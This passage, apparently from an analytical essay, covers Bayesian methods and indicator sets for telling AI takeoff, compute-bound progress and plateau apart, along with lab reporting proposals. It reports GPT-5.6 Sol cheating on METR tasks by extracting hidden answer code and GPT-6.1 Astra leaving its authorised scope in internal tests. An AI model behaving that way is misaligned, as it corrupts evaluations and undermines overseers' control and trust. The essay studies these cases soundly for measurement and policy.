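| One company's tenfold larger run gains under 5 ECI points | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Three companies' tenfold larger runs all gain under 5 points | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Progress stalls only where answers are hard to check | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
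| Progress stalls in mathematics and programming too | 0.55 | 0.05 | 11 |

The reports of November 2024 seemed to match the second row because they concerned several companies. To avoid repeating that mistake, an observer should judge each model only after all of its training, including any reasoning training, and shouldn't count a weak result from pre-training alone.

### When the test reaches its limit

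An apparent slowdown can also come from the test instead of the models. METR's suite has 228 tasks, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as taking people from a few minutes to an entire day. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond the end of the suite, and METR has to extrapolate from a handful of failures. A far better model may then get a score similar to its predecessor's, or one or two extra successes may increase the estimate enormously.

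OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused both problems at once. METR tested it in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same software. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained a task's expected answer. METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways. The last column compares each result with the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released five months before Sol.

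| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Apparent trend since Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No progress |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Doubling every two months |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Doubling about every month |

At the recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, the time horizon should have reached about 27 hours. So one way of scoring the same test suite suggests a plateau, while the other two suggest a sharp acceleration. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at that rate. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

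METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. Relying on the trend is reasonable when judging whether one model is dangerous, but the conclusion is not evidence that the trend has continued, because METR assumed the trend in reaching it. The ECI is a better check. Sol scored 6.1 points higher on it than Opus 4.6, which is a gain of 14 points a year, almost exactly the usual rate.

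A test can distort progress well below its limit too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved steadily would move quickly through the first range and then appear to approach a plateau. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

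They also note that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, in May 2026. The lack of later points is not evidence of a lull. Those points would have been most useful from July 2026, when the forecasts of Ge and colleagues' two-part model and METR's exponential begin to diverge.

Adding longer tasks would make the measure useful again, provided that testers decide how to score cheating before they see the results. Until then, an observer can still record that a model has exceeded the suite's range. This counts against any plateau within that range, but it doesn't show how fast models are improving beyond it.

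## What if the true future is not among the scenarios?

A likelihood ratio only compares scenarios with each other, so it can strongly favour one of them even when all of them are wrong. Suppose an observer gives each of two scenarios a 50% probability. An indicator then produces a reading that had a 4% chance under the first and a 1% chance under the second. The ratio is 4, so the first scenario's probability rises to 80%. But the reading was unlikely under both, so the observer should ask what else could have produced it.

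Adding a catch-all scenario, "none of the above", to the calculation accounts for the chance that the true future is not among the named scenarios. Here the catch-all has a starting probability of 20%, and the indicator reading had a 30% chance of occurring if the catch-all is true.

| | First scenario | Second scenario | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the reading | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
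| Chance of the reading | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.060 |
| Probability after the reading | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The first scenario is still four times as likely as the second, but its probability has fallen from 80% to 20%, so a high ratio between two scenarios is no evidence that either is right.

### Why more evidence doesn't fix the list

A set of scenarios is misspecified if none of them describes what is happening. Collecting more data then makes the observer more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose an indicator reads "yes" in half of all quarters. One scenario gives "yes" an 80% chance each quarter, its rival gives it 10%, and no listed scenario gives it 50%. After 20 quarters, the indicator has read "yes" ten times and "no" ten times. Each "yes" multiplied the odds of the first scenario against its rival by 8, and each "no" multiplied them by 2/9, so an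 observer who began with even odds now has odds of about 315 to 1. That observer is 99.7% sure of the first scenario, even though it gave only a 0.3% chance of ten or fewer yeses.

The statistician Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966. As evidence accumulates, Bayes' rule concentrates probability on whichever member of the set is closest to the truth, however far away that is. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used to score forecasters' updates. In the example it is 0.32 bits per reading for the first scenario and 0.74 for its rival, so the first scenario gains about 0.42 bits of support over its rival every quarter, even though both are wrong.

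### What people miss when a list is short

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what a list omits. They showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each reason caused. The full diagram had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two groups saw versions missing three of the named branches. If these students had allowed for the missing causes, they would have added those causes' share to "all other problems".

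The next table gives the results from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), including a repeat with professional mechanics. The last column is the total that people who saw the full diagram assigned to the missing branches and to "all other problems".

| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
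| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the mechanics did a little better than that description suggests. Given the same shortened diagram, students moved about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems", while mechanics moved about 41%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still adjusted too little. In a second study with the car diagrams, people who saw a shortened version also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely.

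Some of this may be a reasonable response to the diagram. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations: ambiguity, how easily the missing causes come to mind, and credibility. Someone who trusts the people who drew a diagram may assume they left out only minor causes. Readers of an official report with three AI scenarios may assume the same about the scenarios it omits.

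Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers a more general explanation. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a description seems more probable when it brings more supporting evidence to mind. Dividing "something else" into named possibilities therefore tends to raise the total probability people assign to it. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of Heuer's book, adds that writing a detailed scenario makes the event seem more likely, and that an event can seem impossible if no story leading to it comes to mind. Heuer's example is the break-up of the Soviet Union, which was hard to imagine because nothing like it had happened in the previous 50 years.

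Expertise may not help much with ideas that nobody has had. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after ruling out its known rivals, and that later scientists then replaced it with one that nobody had considered. Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of a parent's body shed particles that formed the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Critics reply that science now has far more people looking for alternatives. That reply is weaker for AI scenarios, because only a small number of groups write them and those groups often borrow from one another.

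Authors also leave out possibilities they have thought of. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) considered 25 factors that might shape AI before settling on its nine yes-or-no parameters. These allow 512 combinations, which it reduced to about ten typical scenarios. It excluded futures in which anyone can download a very powerful model but nobody does great harm with one, because it thought policymakers had more to learn from the harmful ones, not because it considered such futures improbable. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for planning, but the resulting scenarios don't cover every possibility, so their probabilities shouldn't add up to 100%.

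### Can a catch-all have a likelihood?

The obvious objection to the opening calculation is that the 30% has no basis. "None of the above" covers countless futures, and nobody can say how probable a reading is under all of them. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that scientists should avoid the problem by comparing only the theories they have. An observer who takes this advice can still report that one scenario is four times as likely as another, but can't give an absolute probability for either.

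Someone who has to act on the result will usually want to know how likely a scenario is, and can find out how much the unknown number matters by trying several values:

| Chance of the reading under the catch-all | First scenario | Second scenario | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 0.025 | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| 1.00 | 7% | 2% | 91% |

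The catch-all becomes more probable whenever the reading's probability under it exceeds 0.025, the average for the two listed scenarios. So the observer only has to judge whether some unlisted future could easily have produced the reading, which is simpler than estimating an exact probability.

A mechanical alternative is to spread the catch-all's probability evenly over the possible results. Twenty quarters can produce anywhere from 0 to 20 yeses, so each total gets a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%. The scenario that gave "yes" an 80% chance gives exactly ten yeses a 0.2% chance. If the catch-all started at 10% and the two listed scenarios at 45% each, ten yeses would raise the catch-all to 84%. Sixteen yeses, the number the first scenario predicts, would lower it to about 5%. The catch-all therefore loses probability when a listed scenario predicts well, unlike a vague scenario that can be read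 as fitting any result.

An even split of probability depends on how the observer groups the possible results. If a year's gain can fall into three ranges, each gets a third, but splitting the top range in two raises its total to a half. The observer should therefore fix the ranges before seeing the reading.

### Futures that the three scenarios leave out

**Reasoning models.** In late 2024, people debated whether larger pre-training runs would keep producing gains or hit a "wall". Suppose the first view had predicted that the best ECI score would rise by 8 points a year and the second had predicted 2, both with a standard deviation of 3 points. The actual pace was about 15 points a year. That result favours the first view over the second by nearly 800 to 1, even though the first view gave only a 1% chance of a rise that large. Much of the progress came from reasoning training, which neither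 view included. OpenAI had previewed o1 two months before the reports of a wall, so anyone who reviewed the list of scenarios that autumn could have added reasoning training.

**Narrow acceleration.** Takeoff is usually described as a speedup in AI's abilities in general, but the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms could accelerate alone. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, broad abilities benefit from better algorithms but don't help to improve them. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if each 1% gain in it raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. Broad abilities accelerate too only if that percentage is still above 1 after subtracting the rate at which efficiency gains lose their effect on those abilities.

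For example, suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by 1.2%, but also weakens the effect of further gains on broad abilities by 0.3%. By the time efficiency has risen 100-fold, it is growing at 2.5 times its original rate, while broad abilities are improving at only 63% of theirs. Broad abilities could lag like this if hard-to-check tasks need data that better algorithms can't supply. An observer who tracked efficiency would conclude that a takeoff was under way, while one who tracked performance on messy real-world work might think AI was approaching a plateau. Cunningham and colleagues add that the split might not last, because a narrow system could discover a method that also improves broad abilities, such as learning from far fewer examples.

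**Growth spurts.** The growth spurts described earlier fade gradually. If training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI repeatedly doubles the efficiency of one of them, the first doubling makes the whole process 33% more efficient, the second adds 20%, the third 11% and the fourth 6%. The observer, with only the three scenarios to choose from, would interpret this as a takeoff that turned into a plateau. If AI then learned to improve the other step, a new spurt would begin.

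**Acceleration through spending.** Better AI can earn or attract more money, which buys the hardware and data to produce still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration even if algorithms don't improve, although they expect large economic loops to work more slowly than software ones. Capability would follow hardware growth closely, so the indicator readings would favour compute-bound progress. Officials who took that to mean gradual progress would be badly prepared for the acceleration.

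### Pauses and withheld models

CFG's 25 original factors included a company crossing a safety threshold that should, in theory, force it to pause. CFG dropped this factor from its final nine because it considered crossing the threshold a cause of other factors. In 2026, pauses made progress harder to measure in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

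A two-week pause hardly matters on an index whose best score rises by 14 points a year, because the score would rise only about half a point in that time. Withholding a model can matter much more, because the best public score may stay flat for as long as that model would have led.

Companies could withhold models in any of the three futures, so withholding is a possibility to allow for within each scenario rather than a fourth scenario. Suppose six months without a new ECI record has a 6% chance under either takeoff or compute-bound progress and a 40% chance under a plateau. With the priors from the earlier worked example, six months without a record would raise the probability of a plateau from 20% to 63%.

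Now suppose the chance that companies are withholding their best models is 30% under takeoff, 15% under compute-bound progress and 5% under a plateau. It is highest under takeoff because dangerous new abilities are a strong reason to withhold a model. If withholding creates a 60% chance of a six-month gap in every scenario, the probability of a plateau rises only to 37%, and takeoff stays at about 30% instead of falling to 14%. If companies have already announced that they are withholding models, the gap provides no further evidence, because it is then equally likely in all three scenarios.

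Political opposition can slow progress too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests. A slowdown caused by such cancellations would resemble compute-bound progress, but a policy change could end it without any change in the technology.

### How to notice that a scenario is missing

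The odds form of Bayes' rule cancels out the overall chance of a reading, so people who work only with ratios won't notice when that chance is low enough to suggest that a scenario is missing. They should calculate it separately, by multiplying each scenario's probability by the chance of the reading under that scenario and adding the results. In the opening example with two scenarios, it was only 2.5%. The calculation should use ranges, because any exact value, such as an ECI score of 157.3, is improbable under every scenario.

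One improbable reading proves little, but several together are a strong warning that none of the scenarios is right. Before taking ten independent readings, an observer could mark a set of results for each reading that has at most a 10% chance under every scenario. If one of the scenarios is right, the chance that four or more readings fall in their marked sets is at most 1.3%.

Overconfidence among the scenario writers is a more ordinary explanation, and it should be ruled out first. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true value, 20 to 50% of the true values fall outside. Seven leading engineers once predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed, and none of their 50% ranges contained the actual height. Ranges that are merely too narrow should miss in both directions. Repeated misses in the same direction,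 or on the same kind of indicator, suggest that a scenario is missing or has the wrong cause.

Sometimes nothing in the data shows that the true scenario is missing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. While efficiency exceeds compute, capability equals compute squared. The data will then perfectly fit an observer's assumption that capability equals efficiency multiplied by compute. If compute quadruples every year, the observer will conclude that efficiency does too. The mistake becomes visible only when compute stops growing and the apparent efficiency gains stop as well.

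For this reason, observers should reserve some probability for the catch-all even when no reading has been surprising. In the car experiment, the correct share for "all other problems" was two to three times what the three groups with shortened diagrams gave it, so someone whose first guess is 5% might reserve 10 to 15%. The multiplier is only suggestive, because the "correct" shares came from other people's judgements, not repair records.

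Observers should also revise the list on fixed dates, such as every January and July. Otherwise they may look for new scenarios only when the evidence goes against their favourite. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends bringing in people with different perspectives. These newcomers could start with the possibilities that earlier authors dropped.

A new scenario must not get credit for readings its author had already seen. After the reading in the opening example, somebody could easily write a scenario that made that reading certain. If the scenario started with the catch-all's original 20% and had a likelihood of 1, its probability would rise to 91%. Instead, it should receive part of the 75% that the catch-all now holds, perhaps 45 points, with the other 30 left for futures nobody has described. It can gain more only from readings that arrive after its author has written down the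 probabilities.

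## How is a discriminating set of indicators put together?

One indicator is rarely enough to separate three scenarios. In the earlier example, a "yes" on indicator B (algorithmic efficiency improves faster while experimental compute stays flat) strongly favours takeoff. But B barely separates compute-bound progress from a plateau, because it reads "yes" 10% of the time under one and 5% under the other. A useful set also needs an indicator that separates those two.

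### The procedure

1. List every pair of scenarios in both directions. Three scenarios give six directions, because evidence for takeoff over a plateau differs from evidence for a plateau over takeoff. A fourth scenario would raise the number to twelve.
2. For each direction, find a reading that is likely if the favoured scenario is true and much less likely under its rival. A reasonable minimum is a 50% chance under the first and a likelihood ratio of 3.
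3. Choose first the indicator with the most expected information.
4. Add whichever indicator contributes most given those already chosen. Repeat until every direction has a reading and the next candidate would add little.
5. Estimate the likelihoods of each later indicator as if the earlier readings were known, so that dependent indicators count for less.
6. Drop any indicator whose readings would arrive too late for the decision they serve.

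Pherson Associates also teaches analysts to ask whether their indicators are redundant or complementary, and to check that each scenario has enough of them. A scenario can pass this check with several indicators that distinguish it from one rival but none that distinguish it from the other.

With seven candidate indicators, there are only 35 possible sets of three, so a spreadsheet can also compare whole sets, in case two indicators are useful only together.

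### Adding a second indicator

Indicator C is whether the best models still gain as much capability from a tenfold increase in training compute as they did in the past. Suppose a "yes" has an 80% chance under takeoff, 80% under compute-bound progress and 15% in a plateau. These numbers are as illustrative as those for B. With starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the two indicators can give four results:

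| B | C | Chance of this result | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| No | Yes | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| No | No | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

For the third row, takeoff's product is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.096. The products for the other two scenarios are 0.360 and 0.029, and dividing each of the three products by their sum gives 0.20, 0.74 and 0.06. A "no" on B alone would have left a plateau at 0.25, and adding C lowers it to 0.06.

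C has slightly more expected information than B (0.215 bits against 0.212), so it comes first. B then adds 0.20 bits. Together they should remove 0.42 of the initial 1.49 bits of uncertainty, or only 28%.

Suppose two candidates remain for the third place in the set. Indicator A, the easy benchmark, provides 0.05 bits by itself. A second group's estimate of B, which repeats the first group's result 90% of the time whichever scenario is true, provides 0.12 bits by itself. Once B is known, the second estimate adds nothing, while A still adds 0.03 bits. A is therefore the better choice, although ranking the candidates by their separate scores would favor the second estimate.

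### If the readings depend on each other

The table assumes that B and C are independent within each scenario, which may be false. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as the capability growth not explained by increases in training compute. Both indicators would then rely on the same compute figures. If outsiders overestimated how much compute the newest models used, both indicators would be biased towards "no".

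Dependence between B and C matters little for the most likely result, a "no" on B and a "yes" on C. If each indicator's own likelihoods stay fixed, dependence cannot move the probability of takeoff outside the range from 0.12 to 0.24, or the probability of compute-bound progress below 0.70. Under compute-bound progress and in a plateau, B nearly always reads "no", so a "no" on B can hardly change the probability of a "yes" on C.

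The probability of takeoff is much more sensitive to the assumed likelihoods when B is "yes" and C is "no". If, after a "yes" on B, the chance of a "no" on C is 5% rather than 20% under takeoff, and 100% rather than 85% in a plateau, the probability of takeoff falls from 0.66 to 0.31. An observer who gets this rare combination should check the compute figures before updating.

### Checking the six directions

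| Favoured scenario | Rival | Best reading | Chance if favoured scenario is true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Compute-bound | "Yes" on B | 0.60 | 6 |
| Takeoff | Plateau | "Yes" on B | 0.60 | 12 |
| Compute-bound | Plateau | "Yes" on C | 0.80 | 5.3 |
| Plateau | Takeoff | "No" on C | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| Plateau | Compute-bound | "No" on C | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| Compute-bound | Takeoff | "No" on B | 0.90 | 2.3 |

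Only the last row is below the minimum ratio of 3. Waiting for a second "no" on B would raise the ratio to about 5 if the two readings were independent, but a late takeoff would produce both readings.

A better solution is an indicator that we would expect to see under compute-bound progress but not under takeoff. One candidate is a fall in the compute saved by AI judgement when Jaffe and Sherburn's test is repeated with experiments up to a hundred times larger. We might give that result a 20% chance under takeoff, 75% under compute-bound progress and 70% in a plateau. That gives a ratio of 3.75 in favour of compute-bound progress over takeoff, the direction in which the set needs evidence. After a "no" on B and a "yes" on C, the result would lower the probability of takeoff from 0.20 to 0.06.

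### Will the reading arrive in time?

An indicator's delay is the time between readings plus the time it takes to publish them. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, progress would be ten times as fast as today about 17 months after full automation. A yearly figure published six months late could miss the start of a takeoff for 18 months. A quarterly figure published one month late would reveal it within four months. A regulator who needs six months to act could then do so about seven months before progress became ten times as fast.

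Internal company data can be available quickly if the companies cooperate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported October figures in November. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October, then released its findings on 5 November. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speed-up came from AI.

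### Seven indicators for the three futures

The expected readings in this table are judgements. The latest readings are published measurements or estimates.

| Indicator | Source and interval | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | Separates best | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in the best ECI score | Epoch AI, at each major release | Over 20 points | 10 to 20 points | Under 10 points | Plateau from the others | About 14 points |
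| ECI gain per tenfold training compute | Epoch AI, when a much larger model appears | About 15 points | About 15 points | Under 5 points | Plateau from the others | About 15 points in past data; few recent compute figures |
| Yearly growth in inference efficiency | Studies of model prices, irregular | Over 3.6-fold and rising | 1.9- to 3.6-fold | Under 1.9-fold | Takeoff from the others | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
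| A company's pace of progress compared with a year earlier, at constant compute | Outside reviews, one so far | Over fivefold | Up to threefold | Below its old pace | Takeoff from the others | About twofold at Anthropic, from all causes |
| Extra research effort per ECI point | Company surveys or trials, irregular | Over 15% | Under 15% | Under 15% | Takeoff from the others | About 9%, probably an overestimate |
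| Compute saved by AI judgement as experiments grow | Repeats of Jaffe and Sherburn's test, none yet | Saving persists | Saving shrinks | Saving shrinks | Takeoff from compute-bound | 2.3-fold on one chip |
| Share of research spending used to run AI researchers | Company accounts, unpublished | Rises past half | Levels off while experiments' share grows | Levels off | Takeoff from compute-bound | Unknown |

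The latest readings count against a plateau but don't separate takeoff from compute-bound progress. A twofold speed-up fits both.

Outsiders can track only the first three indicators without a company's help. Of these, only efficiency growth helps much to distinguish takeoff from compute-bound progress, and the 90% interval Tadepalli reports for it extends beyond both thresholds.

### What laboratories could report

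METR's review suggests that public data can miss an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the review, thezvi gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3- to 3-fold. thezvi adds that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

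Anthropic redacted the review's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have best distinguished between the scenarios. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would show rivals how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

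Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could collect and share. The largest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how research spending divides between staff, experiments, data and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, staff numbers by role and seniority, and efficiency measurements at several scales of training.

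The division of spending matters because the growth of research input is calculated as an average of each input's growth, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple in a year while the compute used to run AI researchers grows tenfold. If running AI researchers takes 2% of spending, the return to research is 0.98, and acceleration would sustain itself if one more ECI point added about 16% to research effort. With a 20% share, the return is 0.82 and the threshold is 19%. No public data show which share is closer to the actual one.

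OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. If 60% of a team with agents can do the work of the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported, though the questions and companies differ. Compute may also be scarcer than people, since researchers would give up a smaller share of it.

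**The reporting proposals.** Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed metrics such as capital's share of research spending, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI subverts research. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues suggested that governments consider making companies report three kinds of information, to auditors as well as to officials:

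- **Likelihood of a takeoff:** how far compute, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks limit progress, and how spending divides between people, experiments and running AI.
- **Onset:** the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, and the pace of efficiency gains.
- **Oversight:** how companies decide to use AI more widely in their own research, how they supervise it, and what incidents occur.

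They also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, and cite the US regulators of nuclear power and national banks as models.

Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover AI used in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators to report. Their examples include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

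Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from voluntary reports, whose headline figures seldom discriminate between scenarios. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports Anthropic's claims that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development and takes some part in 90%. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Such rises would be expected under both takeoff and compute-bound progress. As TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) points out, more research activity doesn't establish that science is moving faster.

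Companies often hold more useful data than they publish. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic sorted its research into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it, but released only totals. With the separate ratings, outsiders could see whether the remaining human work was shrinking evenly or becoming concentrated in a few tasks that AI can't do. OpenAI has called for a legal duty to track and publish such indicators.

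### Writing the numbers down first

Someone who chooses a threshold after seeing the data can almost always place it so that the data support their favourite scenario. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses what value of an automation metric would indicate excessive risk, and finds that neither of the companies whose metrics it reviews has proposed values that would trigger limits. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want thresholds specified before anyone decides whether to slow AI research, partly because they fear that a political backlash would otherwise lead to badly reasoned rules.

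People can still dispute whether a threshold has been crossed if they haven't agreed how to measure it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, on her reading of the policy and the review, the company appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised a separate report on where Anthropic stands.

A record made in advance should give the source, date and probabilities that a precise scenario statement needs. It should also specify the edition of the source and what happens if a company pauses training, withholds a model or stops publishing.

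Scoring the record afterwards doesn't require knowing which scenario is true. Each scenario scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a score closer to zero is better. For a "no" on B and a "yes" on C, the scores would be:

| | Probability given to the result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound | 0.72 | −0.47 |
| Takeoff | 0.32 | −1.64 |
| Plateau | 0.14 | −2.81 |
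| Equal chances for all four results | 0.25 | −2.00 |

The gap of 1.17 between compute-bound progress and takeoff is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 2.25, so scoring the scenarios and updating their probabilities are the same calculation. If every scenario keeps scoring worse than the equal-chances baseline in the last row, either the likelihoods are poor or the catch-all should get more weight.

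### When laboratories know what is watched

Pherson Associates warns that "targets learn your indicators and adapt". An AI company has a reason to exaggerate how much research its AI does when it is courting investors, and to play it down when it expects regulation.

The likelihoods should allow for this, because an observer sees the reported reading rather than the true one. Suppose a company in a takeoff would hide half of the "yes" readings on B. The chance of a reported "yes" under takeoff falls from 0.60 to 0.30, so the likelihood ratio for takeoff over compute-bound progress halves from 6 to 3. A reported "no" also becomes much weaker evidence against takeoff, because it multiplies the odds on takeoff by 0.78 instead of 0.44.

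The incentive to relabel progress grows when an indicator's reading has legal consequences. Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent a takeoff could cap efficiency progress, since in his model a low enough cap prevents one however fast capability improves. But companies would then want to describe efficiency gains as something else, and the boundary between efficiency and capability is unclear. If a model writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as efficiency, while Eth and Davidson count it as capability.

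Measures that have to add up to a total are harder to manipulate. A company could mislabel the compute it uses to run AI researchers as customer service or experiments, but the categories must still sum to its total, which auditors can compare with its chips and electricity use. Testers can also replace benchmark questions that companies have had time to train on. They should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one period to avoid a false jump like the one in the Census Bureau's adoption figures.
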